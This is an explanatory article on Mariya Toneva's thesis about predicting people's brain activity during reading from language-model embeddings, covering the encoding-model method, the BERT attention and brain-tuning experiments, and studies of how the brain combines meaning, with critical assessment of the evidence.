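# Mariya Toneva's PhD thesis "Bridging Language in Machines with Language in the Brain"

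## The thesis and its method for comparing language models with brains

Mariya Toneva completed her doctoral thesis, *Bridging Language in Machines with Language in the Brain*, at Carnegie Mellon University in 2021. It links recordings of people's brain activity during reading to the internal states of language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict words in text. Toneva wrote it in a joint programme in machine learning and neural computation, advised by Leila Wehbe and Tom Mitchell.

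In the abstract, Toneva gives two examples of AI techniques that drew on findings about the brain: convolutional neural networks, an image-recognition design that borrows from the visual system, and experience replay, in which a learning system stores past events and trains on them again. Neuroscientists needed many years to settle the findings behind these techniques, and AI researchers needed many more to use them. The findings also came from invasive experiments on other species. Such experiments can't be used to study complex language, because no other species understands it. Toneva therefore proposes to connect human brain recordings to language models directly, with statistics fitted to data, without waiting for a settled theory. Toneva (2022) later called this a "direct transfer of insight between brains and AI systems" in *Why do large language models align with human brains*.

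According to its abstract, the thesis gives neuroscientists a tool for studying how the brain combines the meanings of words, depending on context and task. It also gives AI researchers what Toneva calls the first evidence that recordings of people reading can improve how well a popular language model generalises. Both claims rest on a regression that predicts brain activity from a language model's internal representations. Toneva published experiments on both in papers with Wehbe, Mitchell and others, and the details of data and method below follow those papers.

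### The earlier work of Mitchell and Wehbe

Both advisers had already built versions of this method. In *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008) showed nine people 60 concrete nouns, each with a picture, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. They described each noun by 25 numbers, each measuring how often the noun appears near a particular verb, such as "eat" or "push", in a trillion-word collection of text. For example, "celery" scores 0.84 on "eat". They then used regression to estimate how much each number adds to the activity at each point in the brain.

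Mitchell and colleagues trained the regression on 58 nouns, predicted the brain images for the two left out, and checked whether each prediction matched the right image. The matches were correct 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. When both nouns came from the same category, such as celery and corn, accuracy fell to 62%. Word statistics therefore carry information about brain activity, but a good part of the success came from distinguishing between categories, such as vegetables and vehicles.

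Wehbe, Murphy and colleagues (2014), in *Simultaneously Uncovering the Patterns of Brain Regions Involved in Different Story Reading*, used a story instead of single nouns. They annotated each word with 195 features, from its number of letters and part of speech to the characters present and their emotions. With a regression and the pooled recordings of eight people, they could tell with 74% accuracy which of two passages the people were reading. Wehbe, Vaswani and colleagues (2014), in *Aligning context-based statistical models of language with brain activity during reading*, replaced the hand-made features with the internal states of small neural networks they trained on Harry Potter fan fiction. Wehbe's thesis, *The Time and Location of Natural Reading Processes in the Brain*, followed in 2015.

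Most of the method was therefore in place before Toneva's experiments, but language models had since improved. By 2018 they were setting records on many language tasks, although no one had given them explicit rules of grammar and no one knew quite what they had learned. Earlier studies had mostly used networks to learn about the brain, but Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, used existing knowledge of the brain to find out what the networks represent. The 2014 study of neural networks had raised this possibility, but few people had pursued it.

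### Brain recordings of one Harry Potter chapter

The recordings come from two kinds of scanner. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the change in blood oxygen that follows neural activity. It divides the brain into small cubes of tissue called voxels and locates activity to within two or three millimetres. Its timing is poor because the blood response peaks about six seconds after the event that caused it. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures changes in the magnetic field outside the skull that arise when large groups of neurons change their firing together. It can take a thousand readings a second but locates their source only to within several centimetres.

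Reading shows why one would want both MEG and fMRI. A word's image reaches the visual cortex after about 100 milliseconds, the brain processes it as a string of letters about 50 milliseconds later, and it processes the meaning between roughly 200 and 500 milliseconds. MEG can follow this sequence, but fMRI records a slow change in blood oxygen that blends these stages together, along with the responses to neighbouring words.

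Toneva and Wehbe reused the data that Wehbe and colleagues had collected for the two 2014 studies. The text is chapter 9 of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which appeared on a screen one word at a time, half a second per word. With 5,176 words the chapter took about 45 minutes. Nine people read it in the fMRI scanner, and the researchers discarded one recording because of artefacts, which leaves eight. All of them already knew the story from the books or the films. Three people read the same chapter in MEG. (Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard (2023), in *Mapping Brains with Language Models*, a survey of the field, list eight MEG readers for this dataset, but the 2014 and 2019 papers used three.)

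The fMRI scanner took one image every two seconds, so each image covered four words. After cleaning, each reader's data contained 25,000 to 31,000 voxels of cortex, each three millimetres on a side. The MEG helmet had 306 sensors at 102 places around the head, and the researchers divided the signal into 25-millisecond bins, which gave 20 time points per word.

Using a real chapter is unusual, because most brain experiments on language compare two conditions that differ in one respect, such as sentences and lists of words. The results of those experiments are easy to interpret but may not apply to ordinary reading. Reading a chapter of a novel is close to ordinary reading, but word length, grammar, meaning and plot all vary at once, so researchers have to separate their effects in the analysis. Each participant also read the chapter only once, so the researchers could not average repeated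 recordings to reduce noise, as many fMRI studies do.

### From text to a predicted brain image

The same chapter describes the language model. The example here is BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in hidden words; the 2019 paper also covers three others. Toneva and Wehbe used a version of BERT with 12 layers, or successive processing stages. Each layer produces a list of 768 numbers for every word, called an embedding. A word embedding represents a word by itself, so "bank" always has the same numbers. In a context embedding, which represents a word together with the words before it, "bank" has different numbers after "river" than after "robbed the". To control the amount of context, Toneva and Wehbe gave the network only the most recent *k* words and varied *k*.

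An encoding model then connects these numbers to the recordings. It is a regression that predicts brain activity from features of what the person reads. Toneva and Wehbe built the fMRI version as follows.

1. They extracted the embedding of every word from one chosen layer.
2. They averaged the embeddings of the four words that fell within each two-second scan. This gives one list of 768 numbers per scan, and about 1,300 scans in all (5,176 divided by 4 is 1,294).
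3. They joined the lists from the four preceding scans end to end. The activity at scan *t* thus depends on the text at scans *t*−1, *t*−2, *t*−3 and *t*−4, or two to eight seconds earlier, a window that contains the six-second peak of the blood response. Each delay has its own weights, so the regression can learn the shape of the response separately for each voxel.
4. They split the chapter into four parts, fitted the regression on three of them and predicted the brain activity for the fourth, then rotated until each part had served as the test.

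The joined list has 4 × 768 = 3,072 numbers, so the regression needs 3,072 weights for every voxel. Three quarters of the chapter supplies only about 970 scans to learn them from. With more unknowns than observations, ordinary regression has no unique answer: endless sets of weights would reproduce the training data perfectly, noise included, and most of them would predict new text badly. Ridge regression deals with this by charging a price for large weights. For each voxel it finds the weights *W* that minimise

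‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where *Y* is the recorded activity of the voxel over time and *X* holds the 3,072 numbers for each scan. The first term is the prediction error and the second grows with the size of the weights. The solution is W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, with I the identity matrix. Without the λ the matrix XᵀX would have no inverse here, since it measures 3,072 by 3,072 but comes from only about 970 rows of data. Adding λ along the diagonal makes it invertible.

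A larger λ shrinks the regression's predictions further towards the average. Toneva and Wehbe chose λ separately for every voxel by splitting the training data again and testing different values within it. A voxel that has little to do with the text tends to get a large λ, so its predictions stay close to the average. For one layer of one model, the procedure fits between 77 and 95 million weights over the whole cortex of one reader.

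The MEG signal has no lag and is sampled faster than the words appear, so the regression uses each word's embedding without averaging or delays. It predicts the signal at every sensor for each of the 20 time points.

### Scoring the predictions

The score is based on the matching test from the noun study. Toneva and Wehbe took 20 consecutive scans from the held-out recording, covering 40 seconds or about 80 words. They compared these with two predicted stretches, one for the same moment and one for a random other moment, and picked the one that was closer in Euclidean distance. Prediction accuracy is the share of correct picks over many repetitions, and chance is 50%. They used 20 scans because a single scan is so noisy that accuracy would be near chance. To increase the signal, they also scored each voxel together with its near neighbours on the cortical surface. For MEG, they compared sets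 of 20 randomly chosen words.

Some voxels will score above 50% by luck, and with 25,000 or more voxels, that could produce many false discoveries on a map. Toneva and Wehbe's rule uses the voxels that score below 50% to correct for this. Only luck would put a voxel below chance, so these scores show how widely luck alone spreads the results. Suppose 49 voxels score 44% or less. The rule adds one to that count, divides by the number of voxels that score 56% or more, and accepts 56% as the threshold only if the result is at most 0.05. At least 1,000 voxels would therefore have to score 56% or more.

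That rule guards against chance but not against shallow explanations, which can also produce a high score. Karamolegkou and colleagues show this with a thought experiment on single words. Imagine that brain activity reflects only whether a word is long or short, and that the regression learns this perfectly. It would always be right for the half of pairs with one long and one short word, and right by chance for half of the rest, for a total of 75%. The 77% for nouns and the 74% for stories look less impressive beside that number. Stretches of 20 scans have the same problem, since a clean trace of word length alone would identify nearly any stretch of text. Real recordings are far too noisy for such perfect tracking, so the thought experiment does not show that word length explains the published scores, only that scores of this size cannot rule it out by themselves.

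### What a good prediction shows

Researchers use "brain alignment" to mean how well a model's embeddings predict brain activity through an encoding model. Elsewhere in AI research, an aligned system is one that does what people intend. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and *Mariya Toneva*, a short biography in The Transmitter, describes the research as a guide to "more human-aligned AI systems". The procedure above does not measure whether a system does what people intend. BERT, for example, can have high brain alignment even though it fills in missing words and does not follow instructions. An encoding model also does not show whether being closer to the brain would make a system's behaviour safer or more useful.

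When a layer's embeddings successfully predict activity in a brain region, Toneva and Wehbe conclude only that the layer "shares information" with that region. Something that varies in the embeddings from one stretch of text to the next also varies in the region's blood flow, and a weighted sum of the embedding values is enough to predict that variation. The network and the brain may still compute the information differently or use it for different purposes. The embedding has 768 numbers per word and represents many properties of the text at once, but predicting a voxel's activity may require only one of those properties.

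Toneva (2026) gives an example in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* where the information shared by the model and the brain is trivial. Models that have only processed written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to speech. Longer written words tend to have more sounds, so a model that represents the number of letters can predict activity in a region that responds to the number of sounds. Toneva's team noticed this because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In a region whose function is unknown, researchers could mistake the same coincidence for a discovery.

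The regression yields a map of well-predicted voxels, but to say what a layer contains, a researcher also needs some knowledge of what those voxels do. This invites an error known as reverse inference. Suppose that counting objects activates a certain region, and that another experiment found the same region active during silent speech. This does not establish that people count by talking to themselves, because the region may take part in many activities. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) explains that such reasoning is not deductively valid, though it can carry some information. It is more informative when the region is more selective, meaning that fewer mental processes activate it.

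Toneva and Wehbe interpreted a match only if the region's function was well established for a similar task, as with the visual cortex and letters on a screen, or if they could rely on an earlier experiment. For language, they used one by Lerner and colleagues (2011), in which some areas responded consistently across listeners even to disconnected words, while others did so only for connected passages such as sentences and paragraphs. If a layer predicts activity in areas that respond only to connected passages, they take it to contain information about longer context.

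The other situation is an overlap within the same experiment. They predict the recordings from the embedding, from a known property such as word length, and from both together. They then add the two separate accuracies and subtract the joint one to estimate what the embedding and the property have in common. In MEG, this detected word length over the visual cortex from about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared, the expected place and time.

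The overlap test is the stronger of these safeguards because it measures the property in question instead of assuming it from the location. The argument from regions is still a reverse inference, though a better supported one, and its strength depends on how well Lerner and colleagues' division of the language areas holds for people reading a novel one word at a time.

Toneva and Wehbe also chose not to rank models against each other by their scores, because two networks may hold the same information in different arrangements, and one arrangement may be easier for a regression to use. They compared each network only with itself, changing one thing at a time: the layer, the number of context words, or the way a layer weighs those words.

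## Using brain recordings to test and change language models

In a 2019 paper, Toneva and Wehbe used the Harry Potter recordings to find out how much context four language models retain. They then altered one of the models in a way that improved its predictions of brain activity, and tested whether its grammar improved too. In a second paper that year, they and Dan Schwartz, also at Carnegie Mellon, trained a model directly on the recordings. All the models date from 2018 or 2019 and are very small by today's standards.

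### How much context four models retain

The four models combine words in different ways. ELMo has two layers and processes the text one word at a time, in both directions, carrying a running memory. BERT and Transformer-XL are transformers, so each layer computes a word's new embedding from all the words in the input at once. Transformer-XL has 19 layers and also keeps a memory of earlier stretches of text, so it can use longer context. The Universal Sentence Encoder produces one embedding for a whole passage, and the version in this experiment does so by averaging.

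For each language model, Toneva and Wehbe fitted two encoding models, one using the embedding of the latest word on the screen and the other using an embedding of the last ten words. If the language model had several layers, they took the ten-word embedding from a middle one (layer 7 in BERT). They then compared which brain areas each encoding model predicted well. Lerner and colleagues divide the language areas into word areas, which lie in the temporal lobe and the inferior frontal gyrus, and passage areas, which include the angular gyrus, the precuneus and several frontal areas. The passage areas need connected text, so only an embedding that retains context should predict them well.

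ELMo, BERT and Transformer-XL fitted this expectation fairly well. Their word embeddings mainly predicted the temporal word areas, while their ten-word embeddings predicted parts of both the word areas and the passage areas. The word embeddings predicted hardly any voxels that the ten-word embeddings did not, so the ten-word embeddings probably still contain the latest word. Toneva and Wehbe suggest that this is because the models are trained to predict a word at a given position, which requires both the nearby words and the wider context.

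The Universal Sentence Encoder's ten-word embedding predicted a much smaller part of the passage areas and did poorly in the word areas. Averaging may explain this, since it loses most of the word order and doesn't single out the latest word. But the embedding also has only 512 numbers, compared with 768 for BERT and 1,024 for Transformer-XL, and Toneva and Wehbe warn against comparing scores between networks.

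They next varied the context from one word to about 40 and repeated the analysis for every layer of the other three models. With more than 15 words of context, the middle layers of all three models predicted brain activity best. The deepest layers' predictions improved sharply as the context grew towards ten words and then got worse. Only Transformer-XL kept improving as the context grew, as its designers intended.

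BERT's first layer behaved differently from those of the other two models. When Toneva and Wehbe subtracted the first layer's accuracy from that of BERT's later layers, the resulting curves looked much like Transformer-XL's. They inferred that the first layer mixes the word embeddings in a way that loses longer context.

### Replacing learned attention with an average

Transformers mix words through a step called attention. Each layer multiplies every word's embedding by three learned matrices, which gives the word a query, a key and a value. To update one word, the layer compares its query *q* with the key *k* of every word in the input. Each comparison gives a score, q·k/√d, where *d* is the length of the key. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

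weight of word *j* = exp(score *j*) / sum of exp(score) over all words

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. BERT does this twelve times in parallel in every layer, with different matrices each time.

If the scores for updating "deliver" in "owls deliver letters" are 2, 0 and 1, their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72. The weights are then 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so "owls" dominates the result. Toneva and Wehbe replaced the query and key matrices of one layer with zeros, which makes every score 0 and every exponential 1, so each of the three words gets a weight of 1/3. They also replaced the value matrix with the identity matrix, which leaves the embeddings unchanged, so the output is a plain average of the three embeddings. The three results don't become identical, because BERT adds each word's own embedding back in after the attention step.

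Toneva and Wehbe call this uniform attention. They applied it to one layer of BERT at a time, without retraining, and measured how well the altered layer predicted the fMRI recordings. Layers 1 to 6 predicted brain activity better with uniform attention, for contexts of up to 25 words, but the deep layers, except the last, predicted it worse. They had expected the change to make predictions worse because it removes something the model had learned, and they write that the improvement happened "surprisingly and against our expectations". The effects were small, with the axis of their plot running from about −3% to +1%.

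### Whether the altered model handles grammar better

A change that brings BERT closer to the brain might also make it better at language. Toneva and Wehbe tested this with Marvin and Linzen's grammar tests, which need no further training and so leave the altered layer as it is. Each test hides one word in a sentence and checks whether BERT gives the grammatical option a higher score. For "the game that the guard hates ___ bad", BERT should score "is" higher than "are". The tests cover 13 sentence types, with 120 to 22,400 examples each. Ten types test subject-verb agreement, and three test reflexive pronouns such as "himself".

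Altered versions of BERT significantly beat the original on 8 of the 13 types and roughly matched it on four others. Accuracy rose most, from 0.85 to 0.93, for verbs separated from their subject by a prepositional phrase, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". As a control, Toneva and Wehbe altered layer 11, where uniform attention had worsened brain prediction most. That version did no better than the original on 12 of the 13 types.

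The table gives their scores for five of the types. Stars mark significant improvements, which they report for layers 1, 2 and 6. The bottom row is a simple average of the published scores for all 13 types.

| Sentence type | Original | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.93* | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Verb after an object relative clause | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.92* | 0.86 |
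| Verb inside an object relative clause without "that" | 0.79 | 0.83* | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Reflexive pronoun, simple sentence | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99* | 0.95 |
| Reflexive pronoun after a relative clause | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84* | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Average of all 13 types | 0.885 | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.850 | 0.888 | 0.862 |

The detailed results look weaker than the headline. The eight improvements come from three different altered models, with four from layer 6 and two each from layer 1 and layer 2. Using the finding would mean picking one alteration or testing a combination, which Toneva and Wehbe did not do. Each alteration also lowers accuracy on some sentences. Altering layer 2, for example, lowers accuracy inside object relative clauses without "that" from 0.79 to 0.72, the same score as the layer 11 control. On average, altering layer 1, 2 or 6 makes almost no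 difference.

Layers 4 and 5 are a bigger problem for the argument. Uniform attention improved their brain predictions, so if better brain predictions went along with better grammar, their grammar scores should have risen too. Instead, their average scores fell to 0.852 and 0.850, below the layer 11 control. When sentence types are weighted by their number of examples, the losses are about 6 and 7 points, compared with 3 for layer 11. Toneva and Wehbe describe the performance of layers 3 to 5 as "similar" to that of the other early layers, but the scores in their supplement don't support this.

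One of the three anonymous reviewers of Toneva and Wehbe's paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS was also unconvinced that the altered models clearly differed from the original. This reviewer suspected that some other signal, such as performance on a syntactic task, could have led to the same alteration. That seems logically right to me, because the recordings only helped to choose which layers to alter and no brain data entered BERT's weights, but nobody had tested it. The reviewer also called the alteration "somewhat of a hack", because one would have to retrain BERT with the new design to learn whether it has any practical benefit.

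### Training BERT on the recordings

In *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) used brain recordings to change a language model's weights. Schwartz had already done similar work with Mitchell, Toneva's other adviser. In *Understanding language-elicited EEG data by predicting it from a fine-tuned language model*, Schwartz and Mitchell (2019) further trained a language model to predict electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. The newer study also tested whether what the model learned carried over to new people and to another kind of recording, which the EEG study had not done.

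Schwartz and colleagues used brain recordings of people reading the same Harry Potter chapter, nine in fMRI and eight in MEG, compared with three in MEG for the first paper. For each fMRI image, they gave BERT the 20 words shown in the preceding ten seconds. BERT places a marker at the start of its input, and the marker's embedding summarizes the whole sequence. A linear layer predicted the activity of every voxel from this embedding. For MEG, the model predicted the signal at every sensor and time point for each content word, or 6,120 values per word.

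In an ordinary encoding model, the embeddings stay fixed and only the regression weights change. Here the researchers first trained the linear layer for 10 passes through the data, then trained it together with all of BERT for another 20, so that prediction errors also changed the embeddings. They compared this model with one in which they trained only the linear layer and left BERT unchanged. They trained each model on three of the four scanning runs and tested it on the fourth with a version of the matching test.

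The trained models predicted fMRI activity more accurately than unaltered BERT in many voxels, especially in areas that process language. Schwartz and colleagues show the gains in curves and brain maps but don't summarize them in a single number. The models also overfitted. Over the whole brain, including voxels that have little to do with language, some of their predictions were worse than guessing each voxel's average.

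The gains also transferred between people. The researchers trained BERT on recordings from the person whose brain activity was easiest to predict, froze it, and fitted only a new linear layer for each of the others. This version again predicted brain activity better than unaltered BERT, so the training had captured more than one person's quirks or the noise in one set of recordings.

Adding MEG training before the fMRI training improved BERT's predictions marginally for some people, but for others the predictions got worse or stayed the same. In language areas, predictions improved for many participants even where the overall difference was small. A single model trained on everyone's fMRI and MEG data performed better than unaltered BERT, but not better than the models trained for each person.

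It is less clear what BERT learned. After training, the summary marker in layers 8 and 9 attended less to another marker that only signals the end of a sequence. Earlier research suggested that BERT attends to this end marker when part of a layer has no useful function for the input. The summary may therefore have improved simply because it drew more on the actual words, and training on some quite different task might have the same effect. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the shift is specific to brain data. They also found more verbs of movement and more commands among the 146 of 1,168 examples whose predictions changed most, but they call this analysis preliminary.

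To check whether this training had damaged the models, Schwartz and colleagues tested two of them on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Most scores rose slightly. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the score rose from 61.0 to 65.4 for the model trained first on MEG and to 62.0 for the model trained on all participants' data. On a task that asks how similar two sentences are, the score fell from 89.7 to 89.3 and 88.6, respectively. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (2019) asked how much the scores would vary if BERT's training were restarted with different random settings. The paper doesn't include that comparison, and Schwartz and colleagues conclude only that the training does no harm. Toneva's group later applied this kind of training to speech models and called it brain-tuning, for example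 in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025).

### The claim of "first evidence"

Other researchers, including Toneva's adviser, had used brain data to improve representations of language before Toneva claimed, in the abstract of *Bridging Language in Machines with Language in the Brain*, "the first evidence" that brain recordings can improve a language model.

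Fyshe, Talukdar and colleagues (2014), in *Interpretable Semantic Vectors from a Joint Model of Brain- and Text-Based Meaning*, a paper that Mitchell co-wrote, built word embeddings from text statistics and brain recordings together. Their text data covered about 17,000 nouns, and their recordings covered the 60 nouns of the 2008 study. They looked for embeddings *A* that minimise

‖X − A·D₁‖² + ‖Y − A′·D₂‖² + λ‖A‖₁

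where *X* holds the text statistics, *Y* holds one person's brain recordings, and *A′* is the part of *A* that belongs to the 60 nouns. *D₁* and *D₂* translate the embeddings back into text statistics and brain activity. The last term pushes most of the numbers in *A* to zero, which makes the embeddings easier to interpret. Because the 60 nouns must fit both kinds of data, the recordings shift their embeddings, and this in turn affects other words that people use in similar ways.

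The joint embeddings agreed better than text-only ones with people's answers to 218 questions about the nouns, such as "Is it alive?". They were also better at matching nouns to other people's fMRI recordings, beating the best text-only version by 6% on average. The advantage held when Fyshe and colleagues used recordings for only 30 of the nouns and tested the other 30. They believed they were the first to build brain data into such embeddings. However, their method gives each word one fixed embedding and is not a deep neural network, and they did not test it on tasks such as grammar.

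Two other papers come closer to the thesis's claim, because they did improve results on language tasks. *Extracting token-level signals of syntactic processing from fMRI* (Bingel, Barrett and Søgaard, 2016) used recordings of people reading to help a program sort words into parts of speech, and reduced its errors by more than 4%. *Advancing NLP with Cognitive Language Processing Signals* (Hollenstein, Bigiolli and colleagues, 2019) added EEG from 12 readers to the input of neural networks for three tasks. Scores rose from 57.7 to 65.1 for recognising relations between people, places and employers, and from 82.9 to 83.9 for recognising names. These tests used the sentences the participants had read. On larger standard datasets, where each word received its average EEG values, the effect was mixed.

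The claim to be first is defensible because it is limited to a "popular deep neural network language model". Hollenstein and colleagues used neural networks built for particular tasks, while BERT was a general language model that many researchers were using. The claim of improvement is harder to defend. Schwartz and colleagues report that the training did not harm performance on language tasks and say that it "may or may not" help. The main support is therefore the grammar tests, where the model improved on some sentence types but got worse on others. Toneva repeated the claim in the 2022 talk without the word "first", as "Brain recordings can improve the generalization of a deep NLP model".

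## Using language models to study how the brain builds meaning

Toneva also used language models to study how context and task affect the way the brain builds meaning. Toneva reused the Harry Potter recordings to study context, and used MEG recordings of people answering questions about single nouns to study the effect of task. Answering these questions is further from ordinary reading, and the analysis turned out to depend little on a language model.

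### Separating combined meaning from single words

Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe posted *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals new aspects of meaning composition* in 2020, and Nature Computational Science published it in 2022. The paper uses the term "supra-word meaning" for what words mean together beyond their individual meanings. For example, readers of "Mary finished the apple" understand that Mary finished eating it, although the sentence doesn't mention eating. Similarly, "green banana" tells readers that the banana is unripe as well as green. Word order matters too, since "John gives Mary an apple" and "Mary gives John an apple" describe different events with the same words.

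Neuroscientists had mostly studied one such effect at a time, using sentences written for the purpose. Toneva and colleagues wanted to capture many of them at once in a real text. This is difficult because a context embedding also contains information about the individual words. ELMo's embedding retains information about up to six earlier words, so it could predict brain activity just because it identifies what the person has just read.

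Their solution is to subtract whatever the single words can explain. Suppose the reader is looking at word *t*. ELMo's context embedding *c*(*t*−1) covers the text before that word. Toneva and colleagues fitted a ridge regression *g* that predicts this embedding from the separate word embeddings *w* of 25 consecutive words, including the one on the screen, and kept what the regression missed:

residual = c(t−1) − g(w(t−24), …, w(t))

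They included the word on the screen because ELMo learns to predict the next word, so the context embedding already contains some information about that word. They also used only the half of ELMo that processes text from left to right, since the reader hasn't seen the later words.

The regression is linear, so each word contributes independently of the others. In an invented example, one number in the embedding tracks ripeness (the real numbers have no such labels). If "green" usually contributes 0.1 and "banana" 0.3, the regression predicts 0.4 for "green banana". If ELMo's actual value is −0.5, the residual is −0.9. This residual comes from the combination of the words, because no sum of their separate contributions produces it.

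Toneva and colleagues then used the residual in encoding models for nine people who read during fMRI and eight who read during MEG. They scored the predictions by correlating them with the real recordings instead of using the matching test.

### What fMRI detects and MEG does not

In fMRI, the full context embedding predicted a significant share of the voxels in all eight language and meaning regions examined. The residual did so in only two, the anterior and posterior temporal lobes, on both sides of the brain. The residual predicted about 5 to 10% of all cortical voxels.

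The posterior temporal lobe is the more surprising of the two, because prominent theories treat it mainly as a site for the meanings of single words. According to one of those theories, words are combined in the left inferior frontal gyrus, but the residual did not predict a significant share of voxels there. Toneva and colleagues caution that low statistical power could explain this.

They repeated the analysis with GPT-2, a transformer, and with recordings of six people watching the film *Hidden Figures*. Both times, the residual again predicted activity in the temporal regions. But GPT-2's residual also predicted activity in the angular gyrus and the posterior cingulate, and in the film data the residual predicted activity in the posterior cingulate and part of the inferior frontal gyrus. The temporal result is therefore fairly solid, but these additional findings cast doubt on the idea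 that other regions play no part.

In MEG, by contrast, the residual predicted the signal at no sensor and no point in time, although the full context embedding predicted it over every lobe. Information unique to the current word predicted the signal throughout the half second that word was on the screen, and information unique to the previous word predicted it for roughly the first 350 milliseconds. Using GPT-2 gave the same result, and so did recordings of one person who listened to 70 minutes of stories.

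Toneva and colleagues suggest that the brain keeps combined meaning active in a way that MEG can't detect. Unsynchronised firing, for example, would largely cancel out at the MEG sensors but would still use energy, so it would change blood oxygen and appear in fMRI. On this account, MEG shows the brief process of fitting a new word into its context, while fMRI also shows the combined meaning that the brain maintains afterwards.

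### Other explanations for the missing signal

In Nature Computational Science's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer objected that this draws far-reaching conclusions from "basically a null result" in eight people. The reviewer wanted a much larger sample or less emphasis on the MEG finding. Toneva and colleagues replied that no suitable public dataset existed, and added data from the single listener. They also softened the abstract's claim that combined meaning "is maintained" by a different mechanism to a hypothesis that it "might be".

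Their main defence is that the MEG data are good enough to detect words and full contexts, and that the residual contains enough information to predict fMRI. This rules out worthless recordings and an empty residual, but MEG could still contain a signal too weak to detect in eight people who each read the chapter once.

The evidence is somewhat stronger than a null result, because in a direct comparison of three residuals (current word, previous word and context), the context residual predicted fMRI best and MEG worst. Part of this pattern may come from fMRI's low temporal resolution, which blurs single words together but preserves slower changes in context. That could explain why the single-word residuals predict fMRI poorly, but not why the context residual fails to predict MEG.

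Combined meaning might also be spread too widely for MEG to detect with its coarse spatial resolution. Toneva and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the voxels that combined meaning predicts cluster in the temporal lobes and lie in the folds of the cortex, where MEG is sensitive.

The subtraction can also leave in too much or take out too much. ELMo may transform a single word non-linearly, regardless of its neighbours, and Toneva and colleagues acknowledge that a linear regression would leave this transformation in the residual. If it drives the fMRI result, the temporal lobes may be responding to single words after all.

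The regression can also remove too much. If "green" made every fruit less ripe by the same amount, the regression would treat this as part of the meaning of "green" and remove it, although a reader might experience it as combined meaning. The regression also has separate weights for each of the 25 positions, so it can remove some information about word order. MEG recordings might therefore reflect kinds of combined meaning that the subtraction removes.

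Katrin Erk raised the most basic difficulty in her signed review. The paper used "supra-word meaning" both for something people understand, such as the eating implied by "finished the apple", and for a list of numbers left over from a regression. Nothing in the paper showed that the numbers capture the meaning people understand. In the revision, Toneva and colleagues called the numbers a "supra-word embedding" and showed that it does not depend strongly on any single word. They did not test which kinds of combined meaning it contains.

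They argue that such a test would not be enough. Even if the residual contained information about who did what to whom, the predictions of temporal lobe activity might depend on something else in it. One would have to label that information in the text, remove it from the residual too, and see whether the brain predictions got worse. Erk accepted this argument. But the argument also means that the experiment locates activity related to some non-additive part of ELMo's context embedding, and that calling this part "meaning" is a reasonable guess rather than a finding.

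### How a question affects the response to a noun

A person who sees the word "dog" may think about different things when deciding whether it is alive and whether it is bigger than a car. In *Modeling Task Effects on Meaning Representation in the Brain*, Toneva, Stretcu and colleagues (2020) tried to find out when the question starts to affect how the brain represents the word's meaning. They reused MEG recordings in which people saw a question, then pressed a button to answer yes or no for each of 60 nouns shown with line drawings. There were 20 questions, which gave 1,200 question-noun pairs per person. They used data from six of the nine participants because the other three had missing trials.

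To describe the nouns and questions in numbers, Toneva and colleagues used ratings from online workers, who had answered 218 questions about 1,000 words on a scale from 1 to 5. Each noun became a list of its answers to the 198 questions that were not in the experiment. Each question became a list of its answers for 60 words that were not in the experiment. If *s* is the list for the noun, *q* the list for the question and *b* the brain activity, their four hypotheses are:

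- Only the noun matters: b = f(s)
- Only the question matters: b = h(q)
- Each adds its own effect: b = f(s) + h(q)
- The question changes which features of the noun count: b = f(a(q) ⊙ s)

*f* and *h* are ridge regressions. In the last formula, *a*(*q*) is a list of 198 weights, and ⊙ multiplies each feature of the noun by its weight. Toneva and colleagues calculated the weights from how similar the question is to each of the 198 others. For "Is it made of metal?", the features with the largest weights were "Is it silver?" and "Is it mechanical?". They also tried learning the weights from the recordings, but this did no better.

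For each test, they removed two nouns and two questions from the training data, trained on the remaining 58 nouns and 18 questions, and predicted the activity for combinations in which both the noun and the question were new. This test is demanding, and it is useful here because all the nouns for one question came in a single block, so their recordings may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the question. A model can't use these resemblances to predict activity for a question that wasn't in its training data.

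Taking the question into account improved predictions mainly between 475 and 550 milliseconds after the noun appeared. For most of that window, the additive model and the one with calculated weights both beat the noun-only model. Toneva and colleagues estimate that the brain finishes processing a word's meaning at about 600 milliseconds, shortly after this window. They conclude that "only the end of semantic processing of a word is task-dependent".

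The evidence doesn't fully support the word "only." Each person saw each combination once, so the signal was very noisy, and Toneva and colleagues say they may have missed some effects. The question might also have an earlier influence that none of the four formulas describes, and the researchers invite others to look for one.

The question also may not change the *meaning* of the noun. A change in meaning would require an interaction, as in the fourth formula, but averaged over all sensors, the additive model did just as well. In the additive model, a question has the same effect whether the noun is "dog" or "hammer", so the effect could come from preparing an answer. The best evidence for an interaction comes from sensors over the left temporal lobe, where the reweighting model did better than the additive one between 600 and 650 milliseconds, well before the median response at 913 milliseconds.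 Over the back of the head, the additive model did better between 200 and 250 milliseconds.

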